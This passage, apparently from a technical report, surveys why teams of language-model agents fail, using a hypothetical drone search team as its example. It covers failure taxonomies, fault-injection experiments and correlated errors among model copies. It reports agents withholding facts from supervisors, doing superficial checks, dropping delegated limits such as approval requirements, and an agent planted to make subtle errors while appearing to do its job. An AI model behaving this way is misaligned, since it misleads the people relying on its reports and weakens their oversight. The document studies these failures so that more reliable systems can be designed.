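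Deadlines put large teams that communicate a lot at a disadvantage. Model calls in Ullah and colleagues' defence game took two seconds each. At that pace, a single agent's 7.2 turns would take 14 seconds, and a hub team's 27.7 turns would take 55 seconds one after another, or less if subordinates worked at the same time. Kim and colleagues extrapolate from their tests to about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. At two seconds each, 157 successive turns would take more than five minutes.

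## Recorded failures and deliberately faulty agents

Researchers can study why a team fails by reading the logs of past runs, or by planting a known fault in a team and comparing the result with a normal run. The main studies of both kinds used software agents that write code, answer questions or operate websites, so applying their findings to vehicles is an inference.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

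For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 logs from seven agent frameworks. Their experts first read roughly 150 logs without a fixed list of failures, noted what went wrong and grouped the notes. Three of them then labelled 15 logs independently and revised the failure definitions where they disagreed. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

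A language model labelled the full collection, and its labels agreed with the experts' at 0.77. The 0.88 agreement was among people labelling a small sample. The published percentages are based on the model's labels, which are somewhat less reliable.

The resulting list, called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), has 14 failure modes in three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
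|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
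| Checking the work | 24% | Incorrect checking (9.1%), missing or incomplete checking (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The percentages are shares of all the failures found, not the chance that a run will fail. Some later papers quote different shares. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives 42%, 37% and 21%, which come from an earlier analysis of about 200 logs.

Many of these failures could happen to a single agent. An agent that repeats a step hasn't necessarily misled another agent, so the 32% in the middle group is not a rate of error cascades. The list also doesn't cover every way a group can fail. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting agents that settled on a midpoint between their views, a case that no single MAST mode fitted cleanly.

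### Withheld, ignored and unchecked

Three kinds of failure on the list matter most for retasking, because an orchestrator that moves a drone relies on other agents' reports and on tasks actually being finished.

The logged example of withheld information comes from a set of simulated phone apps. A supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username should be a phone number, but it used the email address anyway and didn't tell the supervisor. The login kept failing, and the task failed. A drone's agent would make the same kind of mistake if it knew its camera couldn't see through the trees but let the orchestrator keep assigning it wooded sectors.

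In a software-repair log, the agent exploring the code suggested a plausible fix that resembled the correct one, but the planning agent ignored it and moved on. Unlike the phone agent, the exploring agent had shared what it knew, so forcing agents to share their facts would not have helped with the repair, though it would have helped with the login.

The example of unchecked completion is a chess program. The agents that reviewed it made superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but didn't test it against the rules of chess, and it still had bugs when it ran. The orchestrator in the valley search made a similar check when it confirmed that all nine rows were filled in.

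Withheld information makes up under 1% of the failures in MAST but appeared in most of the wrong kitchen decisions in the robot study. This is partly because agents writing a program together often read the same files, so they have less to withhold. A drone team is more like the robots, since each drone sees a different part of the valley. The low share in MAST is therefore little reassurance for drone teams, especially as Cemri and colleagues found this failure only in runs that failed.

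Checking failures are also common with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the MAST labels to three of them. Incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful runs with GPT-OSS-120B. It is clearly associated with failure, but runs that contain it can still succeed.

A log can't show whether such a failure caused the bad result. If the phone agent had mentioned the phone number, the team might still have failed at the next step. To find out, someone would have to run the task again with the missing message added.

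### What better prompts and structures fixed

Cemri and colleagues tested two changes to ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company. When they rewrote the role descriptions so that only a senior agent could end a discussion, success on a set of small programming projects rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. When they instead changed the structure so that work went back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review, success rose to 40.6%. On a benchmark of short, self-contained functions, where the team already scored 89.6%, the two changes added less than two percentage points.

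On mathematics problems, a prompt with a section on verification raised accuracy by about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier helped almost as much with GPT-4o but made no clear difference with GPT-4.

These repairs take little effort and are worth making. But about 59% of the programming projects still failed after the better of the two ChatDev changes, and the researchers conclude that reliable teams will need deeper design changes.

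### One faulty agent in each team

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, used two methods to make one agent in each team unreliable. In the first, a language model rewrote the agent's role description so that the agent would make subtle mistakes while appearing to do its job. In the second, software intercepted the agent's messages and put errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences. The other agents didn't know that a teammate was faulty.

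The researchers tested two existing systems of each structure on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, 10.5% among peers and 5.5% in hierarchical teams. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, so the ranking of the structures is more reliable than the exact figures. Differences in tasks may have widened the gap, because one chain system and one peer system did only programming, which suffered most from errors, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks.

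Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' advantage to the top agent receiving several answers to the same question. A hub that coordinates drones gets only one answer per question when each drone searches a different sector, so it lacks this advantage.

Performance also depended on which agent was faulty. MetaGPT's team solved 22.0% of the programming problems when the faulty agent was the product manager, which hands out the work, and 26.8% when it was the engineer. This fits the experiment by Xie and colleagues, in which an error planted at a hub spread much further than one planted at a subordinate.

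One example closely resembles drone 2's false report. The agents noticed an error in a piece of code when it had no comments, but accepted the code when a comment beside the faulty line said the bug had been corrected. This happened with all six systems, even though the comment added no evidence and every agent could still read the faulty line.

Planted errors sometimes improved the results. In one run, an obvious planted error led an agent to ask for a correction, and its teammate fixed both that error and an older one nearby. Testing with obvious errors can therefore make a team look more robust than it would be against subtle, plausible ones.

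### Letting agents challenge and inspect

Huang and colleagues then tried two defences. They told every agent it could challenge the messages it received, and they added an inspector agent that read and corrected all messages. The table gives the percentage of programming problems that a chain of three agents solved.

| Condition | No defence | Challenges | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
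| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty role description | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors put into messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With the faulty role description, the two defences together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost, or 96.4%. When no agent was faulty, using both defences did not lower the score, although using challenges alone lowered it slightly.

This recovery is impressive, but errors are easier to catch in programming because the message contains the code, so a second agent can find a bug by reading it. An agent inspecting search reports would also need the flight track or a picture.

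This study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Its results also do not mean that language models make a team easier to mislead than fixed rules would. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that, across several network structures, teams of language-model agents withstood unreliable members better than teams of traditional software agents did.

### Fifteen faults and a reversal between models

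Huang and colleagues varied who made mistakes and how many. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, tested a wider range of 15 faults, which they introduced in three ways:

- They changed prompts, for example by giving an agent two conflicting roles, making the user's request vague or contradictory, or ordering an agent to trust another unconditionally.
- They rewrote an agent's output, inserting false facts, impossible plans or wrong tool settings, or removing constraints and earlier messages.
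- They rerouted messages, by repeating them, returning them to the sender or delivering them to agents that had no use for them.

The robustness score is the number of tasks a team solves with the fault, divided by the number it solves without one. Each task was run only once per condition, and a team that solves a task by luck may fail it the next time even without a fault. This matters most for the web-shopping team, which solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks to begin with.

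Rerouted messages did little harm in MetaGPT, the only system where the researchers could test them. It kept more than 93% of its successes because ordinary software filtered out duplicate and irrelevant messages. Contradictory or vague requests did far more damage, leaving MetaGPT with at most 13.7% of its successes.

Of the two models compared, GPT-5 had higher results than DeepSeek-V3 in some cases and lower results in others. Table-Critic, the second team in the table below, answers questions about tables and has a judging agent that can send work back for correction.

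| Fault | Team | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | MetaGPT | 45% | 23% |
| Impossible plan | MetaGPT | 56% | 44% |
| Conflicting roles | Table-Critic | 79% | 91% |
| Order to trust another agent | Table-Critic | 6% | 71% |

GPT-5, the stronger model, was better than DeepSeek-V3 at noticing false facts and bad plans. But when the researchers told the judging agent to trust its teammate without checking and then put errors into the teammate's reasoning, GPT-5 nearly always followed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and caught the errors.

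Designers need to be careful with the instructions they write. An instruction such as "treat drone 1's reports as confirmed" could stop a model from making a check it would otherwise have made, and a better model may follow the instruction more faithfully. Using a less obedient model seems a poor solution, since it may also ignore good orders.

When the researchers removed important information from one MetaGPT agent's output, later agents could find it in the shared message pool, and the team kept more than 90% of its successes. False facts caused large losses despite the pool. The valley search's shared table could likewise preserve a sighting that a later message left out, but it wouldn't stop a false report.

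### What changed with the models of 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Huang and colleagues' exact experiment with current models. The closest successor is *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), in which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues ran more than 29,000 tests with DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models. They removed, delayed, shortened or corrupted messages between agents and compared each run with one in which the messages passed through the same software unaltered.

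The most worrying fault was a message with part of its content missing. Among failures with complete records, 76.2% of those caused by partial messages gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with none of those caused by a lost or late handover of evidence. An agent carries on when it receives an incomplete message that looks complete, whereas a missing message gives it a reason to stop.

In some of these failures, the team's answer was right but lacked evidence. In one example, a checking agent accepted a message that was missing three required fields. The researchers counted this as a failure because the task required a supported answer, which is a strict standard for a web search but a sensible one for a drone strike.

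In both studies, the most robust team was the one whose deciding agent had another source, although their rankings of structures seem to contradict each other. Teams that the second study calls flat succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, against 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchical teams. Its flat team is a chain with an extra link that carries the worker's original evidence straight to the deciding agent. Its hierarchical team has a supervisor with a single worker, so the supervisor has no second answer to compare.

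The extra link works because the fault affects only one of two copies. If drone 2 itself is wrong, both copies contain the same mistake, but a later observation can still help. In one set of website tasks, 110 runs lost a table that an agent had requested. The agents later received another table in 82 of those runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. This is a good reason to keep enough battery to look at a sector twice.

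Switching to the flat team structure rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching models rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%. The most harmful fault also depended on the task. In flat teams, corrupted content ruined 99.6% of shopping tasks but only 3.1% of software repairs, whereas partial messages ruined 53.0% of shopping tasks and 100% of repairs. Testing only corrupted content would therefore have made the repair team look very robust. Injecting faults can show that a fault caused a failure, but only for the faults that experimenters choose to inject.

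*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest successor to MAST among studies based on reading logs. It analyses more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own private files, and in some scenarios their interests conflicted.

The researchers found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation. Lead agents often submitted their work before teammates had replied, especially in larger teams. Some reported that a document was "not provided" when an agent they had never contacted had it. Others dropped or loosened limits when delegating a task, such as a price ceiling or the need for approval. In a drone team, a lead agent could drop an order not to cross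 a boundary in the same way.

These failures closely resemble unchecked completion, ignored input and withheld information, but it's impossible to tell from the two sets of logs whether any of them has become rarer, because the tasks and labels differ. Agents in a drone team with one owner should also have fewer reasons to withhold information. The lack of checking is still striking in models this capable, although the trip-planning agents that Rodrigues studied flagged a teammate's error when instructed to.

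### A fault-injection test for the valley search

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to combine simulations with records of real use, because no single method is enough. For a drone team, the simulation could insert drone 2's false report. The following test is invented for illustration.

The drones fly the same search as before, except that drone 2's agent truthfully reports that it has covered only about a tenth of sector 5.

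1. Before the report reaches the shared table, software replaces it with "Sectors 4 and 5 searched, nobody found." It makes the same change in drone 2's own message history. Otherwise drone 2's agent might notice the difference and correct the table, which it would be less likely to do after a mistake of its own.
2. The change happens while drones 1 and 3 still have enough battery to look at sector 5. A separate set of runs could make it later, to test whether the team can still recover.
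3. Each altered run has a clean partner with the same map, weather and starting positions, in which the software passes on the true report.
4. The software records every message as sent and as received, each agent's context before each decision, every version of the table, the planned routes, the flight tracks, the remaining battery and the final report to the operator.
5. The error has spread if at least one other agent adopts it, for example if drone 1's agent drops its planned look at sector 5. Whoever labels the runs shouldn't know which ones were altered.

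Part of the recording software exists. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can inject faults into messages, model calls and tool calls. It keeps matching records of normal and altered runs, but engineers still have to compare them themselves.

The clean runs are necessary because an agent may skip sector 5 for other reasons. If drone 1's agent skips it in 3% of clean runs and 10% of altered ones, the false report accounts for about 7 of the 10 percentage points.

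Suppose a designer wants to compare two versions of the team, and the error spreads in 5% of altered runs with one and 10% with the other. Twenty runs of each would be nearly useless. The worse version would show no spread at all in 12% of such tests (0.9²⁰), and the better one in 36% (0.95²⁰). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of altered runs for each version is about

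(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The two versions together need 860 altered missions, plus the clean ones. The formula assumes independent runs, but ten runs on the same map are correlated, because an agent misled there once is likely to be misled there again. If the correlation between runs on the same map is 0.1, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 820 for each version. Using more maps with fewer runs on each would make better use of the computing time.

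A less ambitious test may be enough. If a team completes 60 independent altered runs and the error never spreads, the true rate is probably below 5% of such runs, since a team with a 5% rate would have less than a 5% chance of that result.

To estimate the risk to a real mission, engineers would also need to know how often drones send false reports of this kind, which they can learn only from logs of ordinary flights. They could also take real mistaken reports from those logs and insert them in the simulator in place of invented ones.

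## Ten copies of one model making a joint forecast

In the valley search, three agents running on the same base model each mistook the hiker for a rock, though they had exchanged no messages. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how often copies of a model fail together on quiz questions in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. The copies' errors had an average correlation of 0.679, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the copies always fail on the same questions. At that correlation, ten agents carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

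The joint forecast involved no vehicles. Most other evidence on copies of one model also comes from text tasks, so applying it to drones is an inference. Two studies of image recognition are closer to what a drone's agent does, though neither used language models.

### How the agents bet

In a prediction market, traders buy shares in the answers to a question. A share pays out only if its answer is right, so its price can serve as a joint estimate of how likely that answer is. Begin and colleagues took their questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and offered one correct and one incorrect answer to each. Ten agents running on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct traded in random order for three rounds per question. Each started with $100 and carried its gains and losses through all 50 questions, so accurate agents gained influence.

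On its turn, an agent read the current prices, chose an answer and stated its confidence. It bought shares only if its confidence was higher than the price, and it spent a fraction of its money equal to the difference. Software set the prices with a standard rule. If the agents hold q₁ shares of one answer and q₂ of the other, a purchase costs the amount by which it raises

C = 100 × ln(e^(q₁/100) + e^(q₂/100))

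and the price of the first answer is e^(q₁/100) / (e^(q₁/100) + e^(q₂/100)).

Suppose both answers start at 50 cents and the first agent is 90% confident in one of them. It spends $40, which raises the price of that answer to about 66 cents. A second agent, equally confident in the same answer, then spends about $24 and raises the price to about 74 cents. That is reasonable if the second agent knows something the first doesn't. If it is a copy repeating the same misconception, the price rises just as much even though the market has gained no new information.

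### No gain from ten agents, or from forty

Begin and colleagues report that a market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. The 2.6-point difference is within the 5.2-point margin of error, so it doesn't show that the market did harm. It is also unclear which market the 67.6% describes, because it appears in the text for ten honest agents and in a table for a market where one of the ten had orders to bet against the truth. Two other sets of runs with ten honest agents scored 68.0% and 70.4%. The safer conclusion is that the nine extra agents brought no measurable benefit. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 agents did no better, scoring between 66.0% and 69.6%.

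The agents tended to all be right or all be wrong on the same question. To compare models, the researchers ran agents separately, with no market and no messages. They marked each answer 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, then calculated the correlation between the marks from different runs. Between runs of the same model, the correlation was 0.833 for Mistral 7B, 0.682 for GLM-4 9B, 0.614 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.588 for Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 0.679. Between different models, it was 0.396.

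*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports an even higher average correlation between copies on mathematics, science and general knowledge, although questions about popular misconceptions might be expected to produce unusually similar errors. Across 13 open models, the correlation ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.78. Most of these models had to answer before giving their reasons, which may have raised the mean. The models in both studies are small by current standards, apart from one 70-billion-parameter model that Begin and colleagues used in a side test.

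### The effective number of agents

The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents that would carry the same information as a given group of correlated agents. It follows from the variance of an average.

Suppose each of N agents is wrong with probability p. Its error, counted as 1 or 0, has variance v = p(1 − p). If the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, their covariance is ρv. The variance of the average error adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, then divides by N²:

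[Nv + N(N − 1)ρv] / N² = (v / N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For independent agents, the variance would be v divided by their number. Setting v / N_eff equal to the expression above gives

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The formula comes from survey statistics, where interviewing ten people from one household reveals less than interviewing ten strangers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1965 work by Kish.

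With a correlation of ρ = 0.679 between copies of one model, ten agents are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679) = 1.41 independent ones. With the correlation between different models, 0.396, they are equivalent to 2.19. The second figure applies only if all ten models are different, since five copies each of two models would still include many same-model pairs. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand copies of one model would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent agents.

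Fortuna and Bertalanič show that when copies of a model answer separately, ρ measures how much the questions vary in difficulty for that model. If the model has a 70% chance of being right on every question, its copies' errors are independent and ρ is 0. If it is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, ρ is 1. A single agent scores 70% in both cases, but voting improves accuracy only in the first.

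In their tests, which were closer to the second case, going from 2 to 30 agents raised the accuracy of a vote by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. On problems that called for a rough estimate, averaging the answers reduced the typical error by only about 6%, and errors common to all copies made up about 87% of the squared error. Averaging would probably help drone agents as little if they all misjudged a distance from the same picture.

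### Whether preference training is the cause

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then to favour the answers that people or other models preferred in comparisons (preference training). Begin and colleagues identify direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for the last stage, as the main cause of the shared errors.

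Their best evidence compares versions of the same model saved before and after DPO. For Tulu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The correlation rose more, from 0.18 to 0.64, in a third pair released by Princeton researchers, but that comparison is less convincing. Before DPO, that model was right only 54.3% of the time, close to guessing, and agents that guess at random have nearly independent errors.

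Preference training could plausibly lead copies of a model to make the same error. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that when people disagree about which answer is better, this training greatly over-represents the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the model starts by giving each half the time. In the standard theory, training multiplies the odds of A by (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β), where β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. With β at 0.1, the high end of the usual range, the odds become 58 to 1, and the model gives answer A about 98% of the time. If A is a popular misconception, nearly every copy will repeat it.

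The Tulu results don't show whether DPO taught the models new mistakes or made them repeat old ones more consistently. Reducing the randomness in a model's word choice also raises the correlation between errors, without any training. The effect on a team is much the same either way. Avoiding preference training would be a doubtful remedy, because the larger Tulu model's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.1% after DPO.

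DPO is also not always the stage that narrows a model's answers most. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through two versions of its training. In the version trained on worked reasoning from two other models, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the original variety in meaning and DPO only 4%. In the version trained on broader data, the figures were 38% and 23%. They measured variety in text, not correlation of errors, and some of the lost variety was wrong answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some combinations of model and data produce answers that are too varied, so narrowing isn't inevitable.

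DPO increased shared errors in the models Begin and colleagues tested, but the training data matter too, since even a Llama model with no fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.36. Karouzos and colleagues also found that the trained models' wording stayed varied while the meaning converged, so three differently worded drone reports could easily contain the same mistake.

### Three copies vote on a sector

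In another invented example, three agents examine the same pictures of sector 5 and vote on whether it is clear. Each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least two agents are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for making agent systems reliable through voting, gives a simple way to include correlation. With probability ρ, all the agents share one outcome, right or wrong. Otherwise they err independently. With ρ at 0.679:

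- The majority is wrong with probability 0.679 × 0.1 + 0.321 × 0.028, or 7.7%.
- All three are wrong with probability 0.679 × 0.1 + 0.321 × 0.001, or 6.8%. With independent errors, this would be 0.1%.

The vote still helps a little, since one agent alone is wrong 10% of the time. The greater danger is that the operator will trust a unanimous vote too much. Suppose the hiker is equally likely to be in any of the nine sectors, and the agents' error rate and correlation are the same whether or not the hiker is in sector 5. One agent's report that sector 5 is clear lowers the probability that the hiker is there from 11% to 1.4%. Three independent reports would lower it to about 0.02%, but three from these correlated agents lower it only to 1.0%.

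The calculation also assumes that the agents are equally reliable, vote without reading one another's answers, and share errors on drone pictures as often as on quiz questions. Nobody appears to have tested the last assumption.

The all-or-nothing pattern is a fairly optimistic assumption. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading decisions by language models, instead lets the chance of error vary from case to case according to a beta distribution, a standard way to model probabilities. With the same 10% error rate and the same correlation, the majority is then wrong 9.6% of the time, hardly better than one agent. No pattern with this error rate and correlation can make the majority wrong less than 7.1% of the time, because any two of the agents are wrong together that often (0.1² + 0.679 × 0.09).

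### Common weights and copying

Agents can agree before they exchange any messages because they have the same weights (parameters). Once they exchange messages, they can also agree by copying one another, though an agent may have a good reason to adopt a teammate's answer.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) works out the case where two agents, each right 70% of the time, report that a sector is clear. Before the reports, the sector was equally likely to be clear or not. If the second report is a copy of the first, the chance that the sector is clear stays at 70%. If the agents judged independently, it rises to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84.5%. The two reports can be identical in both cases, so their wording doesn't show which figure is right.

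A team needs a record of where each report came from, like the one Xie and colleagues keep for each claim, because software can't work this out by looking for similar wording. Bara tested a program that grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations and treated each group as one source. Rewording the explanations changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while having four sources instead of one changed it by only 0.04.

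Researchers can separate the two causes by recording answers before and after discussion. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, did this with teams of up to 30 agents running on Qwen2.5-7B. On difficult multiple-choice questions, agreement was already about 0.97 before any messages, on a scale where 1 means identical answers. On arithmetic problems, it rose from 0.51 to 0.78 after two rounds of discussion, so each round removed on average about a third of the remaining disagreement. These figures count agreement on wrong answers as well as right ones.

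The messages caused most of this convergence. When 30 agents reviewed only their own earlier answers, their revised answers still had about as much variety as six different answers. With discussion, that number fell to 1.8. Accuracy was about the same either way, rising from 10% before any revision to between 26% and 28%. Since discussion increased agreement without making the agents right more often, their agreement became weaker evidence.

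Limiting each agent to a few neighbours mostly delays the rise in agreement. Agreement depended roughly on the number of peers an agent heard multiplied by the number of rounds. In teams of ten working on the arithmetic problems, it was between 0.51 and 0.56 when that product was 4, and between 0.66 and 0.69 when it was 12.

Agents in the prediction market could copy one another through the price, but they seem to have done so very little. The correlation between Llama agents was 0.59 to 0.65 when they answered alone and 0.60 to 0.66 in markets of ten honest agents, so most of their agreement must have come from the model and the questions.

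Copying is a particular problem for teams that combine reports by voting. *Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why for drones that adjust their judgements to match their neighbours'. Voting rules usually assume that each drone has a fixed error rate, set by its sensor, and that errors are independent. A drone that copies its neighbours violates both assumptions, because its error rate rises when they are wrong and its next report depends on their last ones.

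The two causes need different remedies. Counting only the agents' first judgements prevents copying, but the three agents that labelled the hiker a rock would still have voted wrongly. Giving one of them a different model might have helped, although models from different developers share some mistakes. A different model would not have stopped drone 1's agent from relying on drone 2's false report about sector 5.

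### When copies of one model err differently

The correlation of 0.679 comes from copies that answered the same question from the same text. Drones carry their own cameras and see different things, which can make their agents' errors much less correlated.

Bara measured how much separate evidence can help. Agents running on one small model read short memos about a fictional company and estimated its revenue. Software combined 16 reports into a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time if the reports are independent. The range contained the true value only 40% of the time when all 16 agents read the same memo, and the correlation between their reading errors was about 0.72. That rate rose to 92.7% when each agent read a different memo with its own random error.

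Both tests used the same model, so shared weights alone didn't make the reports redundant. However, the agents' errors were mostly in arithmetic, and these vary with the numbers. A model that mistakes grey blankets for rocks might do so in every picture, whichever drone took it.

An older experiment with images suggests the same thing. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained groups of five small networks to recognise handwritten characters. When all five received the same image, their errors had a correlation of about 0.67 to 0.70. When each received a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the correlation was about 0.24 to 0.25. The different angles can't be credited with the whole drop, because the two tests used different sets of characters and the networks in the second were less accurate. The networks also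 weren't copies of one another, since each was trained separately.

If different viewpoints lowered the correlation to 0.24 for the three agents voting on sector 5, the majority would be wrong 4.5% of the time, down from 7.7%, and all three would be wrong together 2.5% of the time, down from 6.8%. This improvement would require three flights over one sector.

A different camera position helps only if it lets at least one agent see what the others missed. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) illustrates this with detectors in a driving simulator. Suppose both detectors find a person, only one finds a bicycle, and neither finds a dog. Even the best way of combining them gets only two of the three objects right, because no voting rule can recover the dog. Before choosing a voting rule, engineers could therefore count how often all the drones'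 agents miss the same object.

Instructions can also make copies differ. When Begin and colleagues gave ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, nearly as low as they found between different models. The effective number rose from 1.57 to 2.05. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, a gain within the margin of error. Roles are easy to assign, but they can't help agents find a hiker who isn't in the picture.

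Random sampling is less promising. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The table gives results for Llama agents, with the effective number calculated for a team of ten.

| Temperature | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 71.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.46 | 69.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.72 | 69.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 3.43 | 61.9% |

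The highest temperature gives by far the largest effective number, but this is partly because the agents make more random mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that raising one model's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the correlation without improving the vote, because the additional answers were spread among wrong ones. A designer who judged a team only by its effective number could therefore choose a worse team.

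Reasoning before answering may be a better source of variety. In the same study, the two models that reasoned first had an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the others. Going from one agent to 30 raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 percentage points, while the other models' accuracy changed by at most one point in either direction. Two models are a small sample, and they differed from the rest in other ways, but most leading models now reason first.

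Engineers could measure much of this for a drone team without flying the drones. They could show each agent, separately, recorded pictures with known answers, then compare the agents' errors when they see the same picture with their errors when they see different views of the same place. The test may not need many agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna used trials with two, three and five agents to predict the effective size of teams of up to 30, with an average error of 5% to 12%.

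## Whether different models make different mistakes

Three copies of one model can all mistake a hiker for a rock. One possible remedy is to run the three agents on models from different companies, much as software engineers proposed decades ago that separate teams write the same program. In tests of both ideas, variety reduced shared mistakes but left many of them. The evidence comes from conventional programs, quiz questions, forecasts and a simulated game, not from real vehicles, so applying it to drones is an inference.

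### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people write the same program without consulting each other. A system then runs every version and takes the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input, so the vote should be far more reliable than any one program.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions and determined whether to launch an interceptor. A program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million new cases and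 compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer after rounding. The shared faults involved students from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes on the same parts.

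The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the programming process was casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also pointed out that the UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided, even though different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led study of 20 other programs, whose researchers included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments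 cannot justify this assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

Voting greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. On average, a single program failed in 7 cases out of 10,000, and three programs voting together failed in 4 out of 100,000. If the programs had failed independently, three voting together would have failed in only about one case in a million, so a designer who assumed independence would have thought the system roughly 40 times safer than it was.

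### The same specification, with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study used five coding products, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 combinations, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

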